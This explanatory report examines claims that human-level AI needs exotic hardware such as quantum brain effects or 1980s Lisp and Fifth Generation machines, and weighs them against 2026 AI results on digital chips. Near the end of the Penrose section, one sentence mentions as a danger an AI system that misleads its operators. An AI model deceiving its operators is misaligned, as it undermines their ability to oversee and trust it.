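# The track record of claims that general AI needs exotic hardware

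## What it means to say that AI needs special hardware

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on digital computers. For as long as the field has existed, some scientists, philosophers and engineers have argued that a machine would need something else to match a human mind. They have proposed quantum effects, chips with circuits that imitate nerve cells, a working copy of a particular brain, and living tissue. The argument matters because people who think ordinary chips cannot produce human-level AI will expect it late or never, and will have less reason to worry about its dangers.

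A substrate is the physical material that a computation or a mind runs on, such as silicon chips or nerve tissue. Conventional hardware means mass-produced digital silicon chips, including graphics chips and similar accelerators. Exotic hardware is any other substrate that someone has said general AI requires. Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people. Much of the literature calls it artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several definitions.

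### Digital computers and what they can compute

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) explained the digital computer by comparing it to a human clerk who calculates by following a book of rules exactly, with as much paper as the work requires. A digital computer replaces the clerk with three parts. A store holds the numbers and the rules, an executive unit carries out single operations such as adding, and a control picks the next instruction. Some instructions are conditional. For example, the computer may jump to another instruction if a certain place in the store contains a zero, and otherwise carry on. These jumps let a short list of instructions govern a very long calculation.

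A machine can fit that description without using electricity. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage planned a computer that would have worked with wheels and cards. Turing estimated that it would have run about 100 times slower than the computer operating at Manchester when he wrote, but it would have done the same calculations.

Turing argued more generally that one digital computer can imitate any machine that moves between separate, definite states. His example was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. A short table can describe this machine completely by listing the next position and the state of the lamp for each position and lever setting. A computer that stores the table and the current position can imitate the machine by repeatedly looking up the next position and reporting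 whether the lamp is on.

Other digital computers are also machines of this kind, but with far more states. The Manchester computer stored about 165,000 bits, or some twenty kilobytes, which gave it 2 to the power 165,000 possible states. Nobody could write out a table that long, so the imitating computer works from the rules behind the table. It keeps a copy of the other machine's memory, reads an instruction from it, makes the change the other machine would have made, and moves on to the next instruction. Computer scientists call this ability to imitate other machines universality. Turing stated that the imitating machine must have enough storage and run fast enough for the purpose at hand. Changing the digital chip therefore affects how long a program takes and how much it costs to run, but not what it can do in principle.

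Even a universal computer cannot do every well-defined task. A task is computable if some digital computer could complete it by a step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory. The classic example of an uncomputable task, which grew out of a paper that Turing published in 1936, is to tell for every program whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program could do this. A programmer could then build a second program that runs the first one on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts, looping endlessly if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs for ever". The prediction is wrong either way, so the first program cannot exist. A faster chip would not help, because the argument does not depend on speed.

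Brains change continuously rather than jumping between separate states. Strictly speaking, so does everything else, and Turing granted that "everything really moves continuously". Programmers simulate continuous processes by calculating them in small steps, to enough decimal places, as weather models do. Someone who holds that no digital computer could do what a brain does has to explain why this would not be enough. The brain might do something that is not computable. A computer might be able to imitate the brain, but too slowly to be of any use, a possibility Turing set aside with the qualification "considerations of speed apart". Or thinking might not be something that computing could amount to, however exact the imitation. People have argued for each of these positions, and each requires different evidence.

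### Necessity, route and efficiency claims

"AI needs special hardware" can mean at least three things. One is a necessity claim, that human-level AI is impossible without a particular kind of hardware. The physicist Roger Penrose made this kind of claim when he argued that human mathematical understanding depends on non-computable physics in the brain.

A route claim is a claim that a given substrate or method will be the first or quickest way to human-level AI. For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked a group of technologists, including the economist Robin Hanson, when they expected it to arrive. Hanson expected computers to become as capable as the brain with or without whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and running a model of it detailed enough to behave as the brain did. He expected this to take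 up to about a century with emulation and two to four centuries without it.

An efficiency claim holds that a substrate would do the same work with less energy, time or money, as when an engineer argues that a brain-like chip could run an AI model on a fraction of the electricity. In the same feature, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave figures that make such claims appealing. He guessed that the human cortex performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second on 20 watts, or at least 500 trillion per joule. But he thought the eventual limits of machine hardware lay far beyond those of biological tissue, and he did not conclude that machines need to be like brains.

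These claims fail in different ways. One working counterexample refutes a necessity claim, even if it is expensive, inelegant and nothing like a brain. A route claim fails if another method produces general AI first. If human-level AI arrived in 2035 without any brain emulation, Hanson's forecast would be badly off, but emulation would be no less feasible. To refute an efficiency claim, someone has to do the same work on both kinds of hardware and compare the resources each uses. It could easily turn out that a warehouse of graphics chips matches a human expert but uses far more power than the expert's brain. The efficiency claim would then be true and the necessity claim false.

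In practice people slide between saying that AI needs special hardware and saying that special hardware would be more efficient. Ruchir Puri, then chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told IEEE Spectrum that traits such as caring, empathy and ingenuity might elude machines for a long time, and he also praised the brain's compactness and energy efficiency. A reader could easily take the second remark as a reason for the first, but it is one only if machines with those traits would need more space or energy than anyone could ever provide. The efficiency claim then becomes a claim that special hardware is necessary in practice, and a machine that does the work with a feasible amount of space and energy would refute it.

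### Ability and consciousness

Turing dealt only with what a machine can do, which is a separate question from whether it has any experience of doing it. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game that tests only performance. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which.

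Many later writers have again combined the questions of intelligence and consciousness. When IEEE Spectrum asked when computers would be as capable as the brain, the roboticist Rodney Brooks changed the question to when they would be recognizably "as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and answered that it would take well over 100 years. If machines became as intelligent as humans much sooner, but nobody could establish whether they were conscious, his forecast would be wrong about intelligence and unresolved about consciousness. The term AGI can also combine the two questions. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who finds that some people who use the term are really asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious.

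The two kinds of claim often appear in one argument. The first premise is that digital computers cannot be conscious. The second is that some ability, such as understanding a story or having an original idea, requires consciousness. It follows that digital computers will never have that ability. If a digital computer turns out to have it, at least one premise is false, but we can't tell which from that alone. A philosopher can give up the second premise and keep the first, which no machine's performance can disprove. The track record is therefore evidence about what machines can do, but it is little help in deciding whether they can be conscious.

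### When a claim has failed

In this report, a claim that AI needs special hardware counts as failed if it ruled out a named ability on conventional hardware and conventional hardware now has that ability.

The rule requires a named ability so that events can refute the claim. They can refute "No digital computer will ever hold its own in an open-ended conversation", but may not be able to refute "No digital computer will ever truly understand" unless its author said what a machine without true understanding would be unable to do. The rule also uses the author's description of the ability at the time, so that neither side can redefine it later.

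A machine that does a task on ordinary chips refutes the claim that the task needs special hardware. If no machine can do the task yet, that is only weak evidence for the claim, because a better program might do it on the same chips. Turing made a related point when he explained why trying the imitation game on the computers of 1950 wouldn't settle his question. He was asking whether any "imaginable computers" would do well.

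Optimists about digital computers have also been wrong about dates and quantities. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. No such program existed by 2000. The language models that eventually passed the test easily run on digital computers, as he expected, but they arrived in the 2020s and need far more storage than he allowed.

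### What the machines of late 2026 run on, and what they can do

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 run on conventional hardware. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote in September that OpenAI had trained its model GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell units, according to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026). These units combine ordinary processors with descendants of the graphics chips once used for video games. Google has trained its Gemini models on its own digital accelerators since the first version, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it used chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia for its Claude models. All of these chips do digital arithmetic very fast and in parallel.

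Besides proving a series of famous results in mathematics, these systems can do long, skilled work on a computer. The nonprofit METR measures this with a "time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50 per cent probability. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that models were still improving rapidly, though their progress had become harder to measure. The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. When *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,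 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. GPT-6 Astra also does well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments where the player has to work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives its score as 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

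### Whether human-level AI has arrived

People still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Huang said in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that "for me personally, I do think we're there". Both men have products to sell, and as the AGI Society pointed out, neither gave a definition or a test. There is no generally accepted test. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Agüera y Arcas, however, told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, which were general even when they were barely articulate.

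There is therefore no agreed verdict on the broadest necessity claim, that no digital computer will ever match people across the whole range of cognitive work. Its defenders can point to real gaps in what current models can do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in one area, the software that runs trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI's internal data and finds that, at 80 per cent reliability, the estimates implied tasks 33 times longer than the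 company's models managed in its own work.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI has fully reached human level, but poor evidence that the chips are to blame. Newsroom America offers an explanation based on training, which is that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, works well where a computer can check the answer and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, where a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Anyone who blames digital hardware for models' weak judgement would have to explain why that judgement improved while the hardware stayed digital.

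## Quantum effects in the brain and quantum computers

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Roger Penrose made the best-known case that a digital computer could never match the human mind. He first used a theorem of mathematical logic to argue that human understanding is not computable. He then proposed that the brain uses a non-computable physical process involving both quantum mechanics and gravity. Other people have drawn a weaker conclusion from the idea of a quantum brain, that general AI will have to wait for quantum computers, but Penrose's argument does not support it.

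### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. Suppose a formal system F is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive both a statement and its negation from it. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such F, a sentence of arithmetic G(F) that means, in effect, "F cannot prove this sentence".

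Suppose F did prove G(F). Anyone can check a proof mechanically, and F is strong enough to carry out the check, so F would also prove that a proof of G(F) exists. But G(F) is the statement that no such proof exists, so F would have proved a contradiction. Since F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), which means G(F) is true.

Penrose argued that a mathematician who follows this reasoning can see that G(F) is true, although F cannot prove it, so her methods must go beyond F. Adding G(F) to F as a new axiom does not change this, because the enlarged system has its own unprovable sentence, which she can also see is true. He concluded that no program captures everything mathematicians can recognize as true, and therefore that understanding is not computable. The philosopher John Lucas had published a similar argument in 1961. Penrose stated the conclusion more carefully in *Shadows of the Mind*,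 where he wrote that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it never proves anything false.

He gave a short version of the argument in a 2018 talk, transcribed in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Opening Keynote* (2018). He emphasized that someone who trusts the rules of F enough to believe whatever they prove must also believe G(F), which the rules cannot prove. He said that "your understanding of why the rules work is more than using the rules".

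His example in the talk is known as Goodstein's theorem. It concerns sequences built by writing a whole number using powers of 2, changing every 2 to a 3, and subtracting 1. The result is then written using powers of 3, every 3 becomes a 4, 1 is subtracted again, and so on. For example, 4 is 2², which becomes 3³, or 27, and subtracting 1 gives 26. The next two numbers are 41 and 60. The sequence grows for longer than any computer could follow, but it eventually falls to zero, as does every other sequence of this kind. The standard axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove that they all reach zero, but mathematicians can prove it by reasoning about infinite numbers.

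But that reasoning also follows rules, those of set theory, and a computer can check the proof line by line. Goodstein's theorem is an example of people going beyond one formal system, but it gives no reason to think that they work without any.

### What the mathematician would have to know

The main objection is that the mathematician may be unable to know that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. The mathematician goes beyond a computer running F only when she adds that F is consistent. She may well be right about a small, familiar system. But a system that reproduced everything a human mathematician can do would be enormous, and it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that it contained no contradiction. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic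 on a few axioms that he trusted, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

She would also have to know that F describes her own reasoning. If she is a machine but doesn't know which one, she cannot pick out her own Gödel sentence, and no contradiction follows. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve, and his theorem does not settle which.

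Penrose raised this difficulty himself in the 2018 talk, saying that people might follow rules too complicated for them to know. He replied that natural selection could have favoured a general ability to understand, which helped our ancestors build houses and mammoth traps, but would hardly have favoured a talent for advanced mathematics. He illustrated this with a cartoon of a mathematician working on a proof while a tiger prepares to pounce. He therefore thinks evolution is unlikely to have given people a hidden algorithm for mathematics.

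This is a reason to doubt that people have a special-purpose algorithm for mathematics, but not that general understanding is computable, with mathematics as a by-product. Language models have since shown how that can happen. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) observes that these models discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people, and that nobody had to build this in. They learned it in the same training that taught them about Pokémon and plate tectonics.

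*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a version of the argument intended to avoid the problem. Penrose supposes that the mathematician's reasoning is exactly F. She trusts her own methods, so under this supposition she can infer that F is sound, and that it remains sound when the statement "my reasoning is F" is added to make a larger system, F′. She can then see that G(F′) is true. But she has used only her own methods and the supposition, both of which F′ contains, so F′ could prove its own Gödel sentence. That is impossible, so Penrose concluded that her reasoning is not F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the faulty premise is instead her certainty that all her own methods are sound, because such certainty can lead a reasoner into contradiction whether or not she is a machine. She can avoid the contradiction by giving up the certainty.

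### Looking for physics that no computer can imitate

Penrose (2019), in *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, maintains that physical laws produce the action of a conscious brain. If understanding is not computable, some physical process in the brain must not be computable either. Most known physics is unsuitable because it is computable. For example, computers have used Einstein's theory of gravity to calculate the signals from colliding black holes precisely enough for physicists to find them in detector noise.

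Schrödinger's equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, is also computable. It allows superpositions, in which a particle is in two places at once. When physicists measure the particle, they find it in only one place. The equation does not describe this change, called collapse, and the standard theory treats its outcome as random. "For me, that was the gap," Penrose said in 2018.

Penrose proposed that the collapse of a quantum superposition is a real event caused by gravity. If a lump of matter is in two places at once, the space and time around it must have two slightly different shapes, and he thinks this cannot last long. The lifetime of the superposition is roughly Planck's constant divided by an energy that measures the difference between the two shapes, so larger superpositions collapse sooner. He also suspects that a subtle, non-computable process selects the outcome, rather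 than mere chance. His case against digital AI depends on this last idea, because a computer with a source of random numbers could imitate random outcomes. Nobody has written down a law of collapse that is non-computable in the way he needs.

Penrose did not know where in the brain such collapses could matter until Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, wrote to him. According to Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, Penrose had never heard of the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffolding inside cells, and was intrigued by Hameroff's view that it carried out computations. Hameroff was interested in microtubules, hollow tubes in this scaffolding that are about 24 nanometres wide. Their walls are made of the protein tubulin, which can switch between two shapes. In *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* (1996), Hameroff and Penrose proposed that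 superpositions form in these tubes and collapse by themselves, and that consciousness depends on this. They called the theory Orch OR, short for "orchestrated objective reduction". On Penrose's account, each collapse comes with a moment of "proto-consciousness", and the brain organizes great numbers of these moments into experience.

Penrose and Hameroff's theory requires lasting quantum superpositions. They estimated that a superposition of a billion tubulin proteins would collapse after half a second. About a thousand neurons would supply that many proteins if a tenth of the tubulin in each took part.

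### How long a superposition could last in the brain

A superposition lasts only until something around it picks up information that distinguishes its alternatives. For example, a molecule that bounces off a particle carries away information about the particle's position, and the particle then behaves as if it had been in one place all along. Physicists call this decoherence. It is a serious problem for any quantum theory of the mind because the inside of a brain is warm, wet and crowded with charged particles.

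In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly quantum superpositions in the brain would break down, starting with whole neurons. About a million sodium ions cross the membrane when a neuron fires, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides of the membrane at once. A single collision is enough to reveal which side an ion is on, and so destroy the superposition. Tegmark found that with a million ions exposed to collisions, the superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Even without a collision, the electrical influence of nearby ions would destroy it in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

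For microtubules, Tegmark considered a "kink", a movable point along the tube where its electrical polarization reverses. He supposed that the kink was in two well-separated places at once and counted only the influence of the nearest ion outside the tube. The decay time in his formula is proportional to a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s), where a is the distance to the ion, m the ion's mass, kT the thermal energy, N the number of elementary charges in the kink, q the size of one such charge, and s the distance between the kink's two positions. With about a thousand charges and an s of at least 24 nanometres, he got 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech and thought take between a hundredth of a second and a second, at least ten billion times longer. Tegmark added that a better-protected quantum system elsewhere in the brain would not help, because it would decohere as soon as it influenced the neurons.

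Hameroff and the physicists Hagan and Tuszyński replied in the same journal in 2002. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, they accepted Tegmark's result for neurons, which their theory does not require to be in superposition, but objected that he had analysed the wrong thing in the microtubule. In Orch OR, each tubulin protein is in two shapes at once, and the position of each atomic nucleus needs to differ between them only by about the width of the nucleus. This makes s some ten million times smaller and the decay time longer by the same factor. They also treated tubulin as a dipole, with positive and negative charge at opposite ends, and allowed for the way water weakens electrical forces. With all these changes, they calculated a decay time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Assuming that a gel also forms around bundles of microtubules and keeps disturbing ions further away, they raised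 it to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds.

*Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 paper, reworked the problem and obtained two more values, depending on how it modelled the disturbance.

| Calculation | What is in superposition | Decay time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Tegmark | Kink at two places in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin in two shapes | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
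| Hagan and colleagues | The same, with a protective gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | Microtubule state, ion model | 10⁻⁹ |
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | Microtubule state, dipole model | 10⁻¹⁶ |

The microtubule figures differ by up to fifteen orders of magnitude, so the choice of model matters far more than the arithmetic. Hagan and colleagues were right that a critic should test the theory its proponents hold. But they calculated their long times rather than measured them, and the longest assume that a gel shields the microtubules well enough. In 2021, an IBM quantum processor working close to absolute zero kept its quantum states for about 10⁻⁴ seconds. A brain at body temperature would have to keep them a hundred to a thousand times longer.

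They also pointed out, fairly, that in Tegmark's formula superpositions decay faster as the temperature falls, whereas real ones last longer in the cold. But they acknowledged that their corrected formula has the same fault, so the criticism casts as much doubt on their own figures as on his.

This dispute matters less for AI than either side's tone suggests. If Tegmark is right, Orch OR fails, and Penrose must find somewhere else for his non-computable process. If his critics are right, the brain may contain a quantum computer, but a digital computer could still simulate it in principle.

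### Why a quantum computer would not be enough for Penrose

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. It changes them step by step according to Schrödinger's equation and then measures them. A digital computer can simulate these steps by tracking the numbers that describe the qubits. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so the simulation soon becomes infeasible as n grows. For 300 qubits, it would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the simulation is possible in principle, so a quantum computer cannot solve uncomputable problems, such as determining whether any given program will eventually stop.

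If Penrose is right that understanding is non-computable, a quantum computer would lack it for the same reason that a laptop does. In 2018, when he spoke of "computers as we understand them", he included quantum ones. In Orch OR, the quantum computation only prepares the superposition. The non-computable part is the collapse, which would have to follow a law that no quantum engineer knows how to use. People have understandably thought that a quantum computer would be enough. Tegmark attributed to Penrose and others the view that only a quantum computer could simulate the brain successfully, and Hameroff, in *Quantum computation in brain microtubules?*, suggested that microtubules "may be ideal quantum computers".

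A hypercomputer is a machine that could do uncomputable tasks. If Penrose is right, the human brain is one, and no other is known. Theorists have described several on paper, including one that would work with infinitely precise numbers and another that would fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. The logician Martin Davis objected that these theorists put the infinity in at the start, usually without admitting it. Physicists also have good reason to think that a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information.

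### The claim that AI must wait for quantum computers

The weaker claim is that intelligence is computable but takes more computing power than ordinary chips can supply. For its 2023 article *Will AI ever reach human-level intelligence?*, The Conversation put that question to five experts. All five said yes, but one added that exactly how smart AI gets "will be decided largely by advancements in quantum computing". This expert thought that too little computing power and small, biased training datasets were holding back the models of the day, and that quantum computers would let models learn from several massive datasets at once.

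A 2022 opinion piece in The Next Web argued that if brains are quantum systems, general intelligence would struggle to emerge from a classical, binary machine. Its author was 99 per cent certain that human intelligence came about through quantum effects. In one sense that is trivially true, because all chemistry depends on quantum mechanics, but so does every transistor in an ordinary chip. Penrose specifies that he means something in the brain beyond ordinary chemistry.

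The philosopher David Pearce predicted that computers with a classical design will never be efficient at complex real-world tasks that require solving the "binding problem", the question of how a brain unites colour, shape and sound in a single experience. The prediction is hard to test because it is unclear which tasks require this.

A user who measures n qubits gets at most n bits of information, although describing the qubits' state takes 2ⁿ numbers. That larger figure is the usual reason people expect quantum computers to offer unlimited storage and parallel work. A quantum algorithm is useful only if it can make the wrong answers cancel one another before the measurement, and researchers know how to arrange this for certain kinds of problem. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors large numbers quickly, and quantum computers should also be good at simulating molecules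 and materials. The known gain for general search is much smaller. Lov Grover's quantum search needs about a thousand steps where an ordinary computer needs a million trials.

Training an AI model is a poor match for these strengths because a quantum computer would still have to read in a huge amount of ordinary data. In reinforcement learning, researchers have found quantum methods that speed up some of the learning program's decisions, but the program still has to wait for its surroundings to respond to each action, and the number of those exchanges limits how fast it can learn. Human abilities also offer little support for the idea that the brain is a quantum computer. If it were, one might expect people to be good at what quantum computers do well, such as factoring large numbers, but hardly anyone can factor a ten-digit number in their head.

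### AI's mathematical results of 2026

Penrose chose mathematics as the subject of his argument, so mathematics is the fairest place to test that argument. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems running on ordinary digital chips produced a series of results that experts had sought for years. Three of them are closely relevant to the claims about quantum brains and quantum computers.

The logic puzzle 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists relied on, the time needed to decide this must grow exponentially with n. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation found by AI, with a proof verified by the proof-checking program Lean. Anthropic published another refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported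 that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The result narrows the case for waiting for quantum computers, because on large enough puzzles the new method, running on an ordinary computer, takes fewer steps than Grover's quantum search through all the possible answers.

In early November a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computing. Its research system, using an Anthropic model on digital hardware, found the proof on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem shows that, for most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

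Later that month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

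This record counts strongly against the claim that AI must wait for quantum computers. Nobody needed a quantum computer for any of these results or for the rest of the progress since 2023. Quantum computers may still turn out to be much better for particular problems, such as chemistry or factoring.

Penrose's strict conclusion is about everything that human mathematicians could ever see to be true, so no list of theorems, however long, can refute it. A defender can also point out that a proof checked by Lean stays inside one formal system, while Penrose was concerned with stepping outside. But human mathematicians very rarely step outside either, since nearly everything they publish fits within standard set theory. If Gödel's theorem gives people an advantage, it is in judging whether to trust new axioms, which is a small part of what mathematicians do.

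Penrose has also made plainer claims, which have fared worse. In 2018 he said that humans can understand statements about infinitely many numbers and that computers can't. The proof that the new 3-SAT method works covers infinitely many cases, because it applies to puzzles of every size. He told Thomas Fink in *Roger Penrose's singular mind* (2020) that people beat computers at certain symmetrical chess positions by moving to a more abstract level, where they can see at once that the game is a draw. Fink thought machines' inability to do this was a bad sign for their chances of "surprising us with original insights". By the end of 2026, machines had repeatedly done that. These claims have failed under the rule that a claim fails when conventional hardware gains an ability the claim ruled out.

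Modern systems also show why Gödel's theorem was never much of an obstacle in practice. The theorem limits systems that never prove anything false. A language model guesses and makes mistakes, and it relies on a checker or a colleague to catch them, much as a human mathematician does. Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture, before anyone had built such a machine. He said that Gödel's and similar theorems show that an infallible machine cannot also be intelligent, but do not address how much intelligence a machine may display if it is not claimed to be infallible.

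### Output without understanding

A defender of Penrose can grant all of this and reply that the machines produce proofs without understanding them. Penrose has argued this for years. He prefers to call the field "artificial cleverness" because he thinks intelligence requires understanding, and understanding requires awareness. According to TubeGraph's machine-made summary of a 2025 interview, he compared AI to mathematics students who cleverly repeat what they have learned without grasping it.

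In *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*, the blogger ejhong suggests several abilities that might be missing. One is telling a proof that explains why a theorem is true from one that only certifies that it is. The usual example is the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians proved with a long computer search, and which many of them accept but do not feel they understand. Others include knowing that a theorem is true before any proof exists, and recognizing that a whole framework is wrong, as Einstein did with simultaneity.

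Some of these are abilities that a machine could demonstrate. If the claim is that no digital computer will ever come up with a framework as new as Einstein's, it is a proper prediction and still open. The difference between explaining and certifying helps a defender less than it seems, because experts have worked through the AI's proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and understood it. The defender can say that the understanding began with those experts, but that would mean the AI found the proof without it.

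In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose distinguished his position from the view, which he associated with the philosopher John Searle, that a computer could imitate everything a brain does and still have no awareness. Penrose held that even the imitation was impossible, because a conscious mathematician can do things that no computation can reproduce. His argument from Gödel's theorem depends on that difference in performance. Someone who accepts that a machine could match the mathematician's performance, and denies only that it understands, holds the view Penrose rejected and can't use Gödel's theorem to support it.

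Penrose might still be right about consciousness. Aaronson thinks Penrose was wrong about AI, but allows that for all anyone knows, consciousness may depend on exotic physics in biological brains. Windows Central's *Nobel laureate claims "AI will not be conscious"* quotes Penrose as saying that these devices will not be conscious "unless they bring new ideas". Taken literally, this means new ideas are necessary for consciousness but might not be enough, so he could accept that the network algorithm was a new idea without having to call its inventor conscious. His most recent public statements add little. FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?* went online in November 2026 but records a conversation from 2024.

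Penrose has said less about the dangers of AI. In 2020 he told Fink that he doubted machines would ever reach general intelligence, and that his main worry was "that people will believe machines actually understand things". In the 2025 interview, according to TubeGraph, he again said that the greatest risk was people taking machines to be conscious, and added that machines that really were conscious would be more dangerous still. He also accepted that AI already outperforms people at many tasks. Most warnings about AI concern what machines can do, so they would still apply if Penrose is right about consciousness. A system that is good at finding weaknesses in software or misleading its operators is dangerous whether or not it is aware of anything.

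## Purpose-built AI computers of the 1980s and the graphics chips that followed

Penrose thought digital computers were the wrong kind of machine for understanding. In the 1980s, many AI researchers complained instead that the digital computers on sale suited arithmetic but were far too slow at reasoning. Governments and investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into digital machines with a different internal design. Ordinary computers overtook these machines within about ten years. But the chips that later made AI work resemble one of them, the Connection Machine, more than they resemble the ordinary computers that overtook it.

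### Lisp machines

Much AI research of the time used Lisp, a language John McCarthy designed in 1958 for handling lists of symbols. A Lisp program need not declare whether an item is a number, a word or a list, so the computer has to check as the program runs. The program also constantly creates and discards lists, and the system has to find and reclaim the memory they used. An ordinary processor spends extra instructions on both tasks. A Lisp machine attached a few extra bits, called a tag, to each item in memory, and its circuits checked the tag while carrying out the operation.

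Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built more than thirty Lisp machines in the 1970s. They disagreed about how to finance a company and founded two, Lisp Machines Inc. and Symbolics. Xerox and Texas Instruments also sold Lisp machines, for tens of thousands of dollars or more each. By 1988 all the makers together had produced perhaps 7,000.

Lisp also ran on other computers, so the case for Lisp machines was that they ran it more efficiently, and for some years they did. According to a review of *The Brain Makers*, a history of the AI business, cheap Unix workstations ran Lisp just as well by the end of the 1980s, and personal computers did a few years later. Programmers also began to write expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, in C and other common languages. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics ended up marketing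 a mathematics program that had once been a minor product.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started a much larger project in 1982. A government-backed computing institute had made the case for it in a planning study, which JIPDEC (1982) summarized. According to the study, computers dealt badly with speech, pictures and everyday language because engineers had developed them mainly for numerical calculation. Engineers had also kept hardware simple because it was expensive, and left the rest to software. Software costs were now out of control, and reliance on existing software made the hardware hard to change. The study proposed a "fifth generation" of computers for the 1990s that would translate languages, answer questions, learn and draw inferences, with intelligence that would "approach that of a human being".

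The designers chose logic programming as the basis for both hardware and software. A logic program consists of facts and if-then rules, and the computer answers a question by finding a chain of rules that proves the answer. For example, it can work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother from a rule that defines a grandmother and the facts that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father. Each use of a rule counts as roughly one logical inference. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's planners, which gives the target as a prototype with a thousand processors that made between 100 million and a billion inferences per second.

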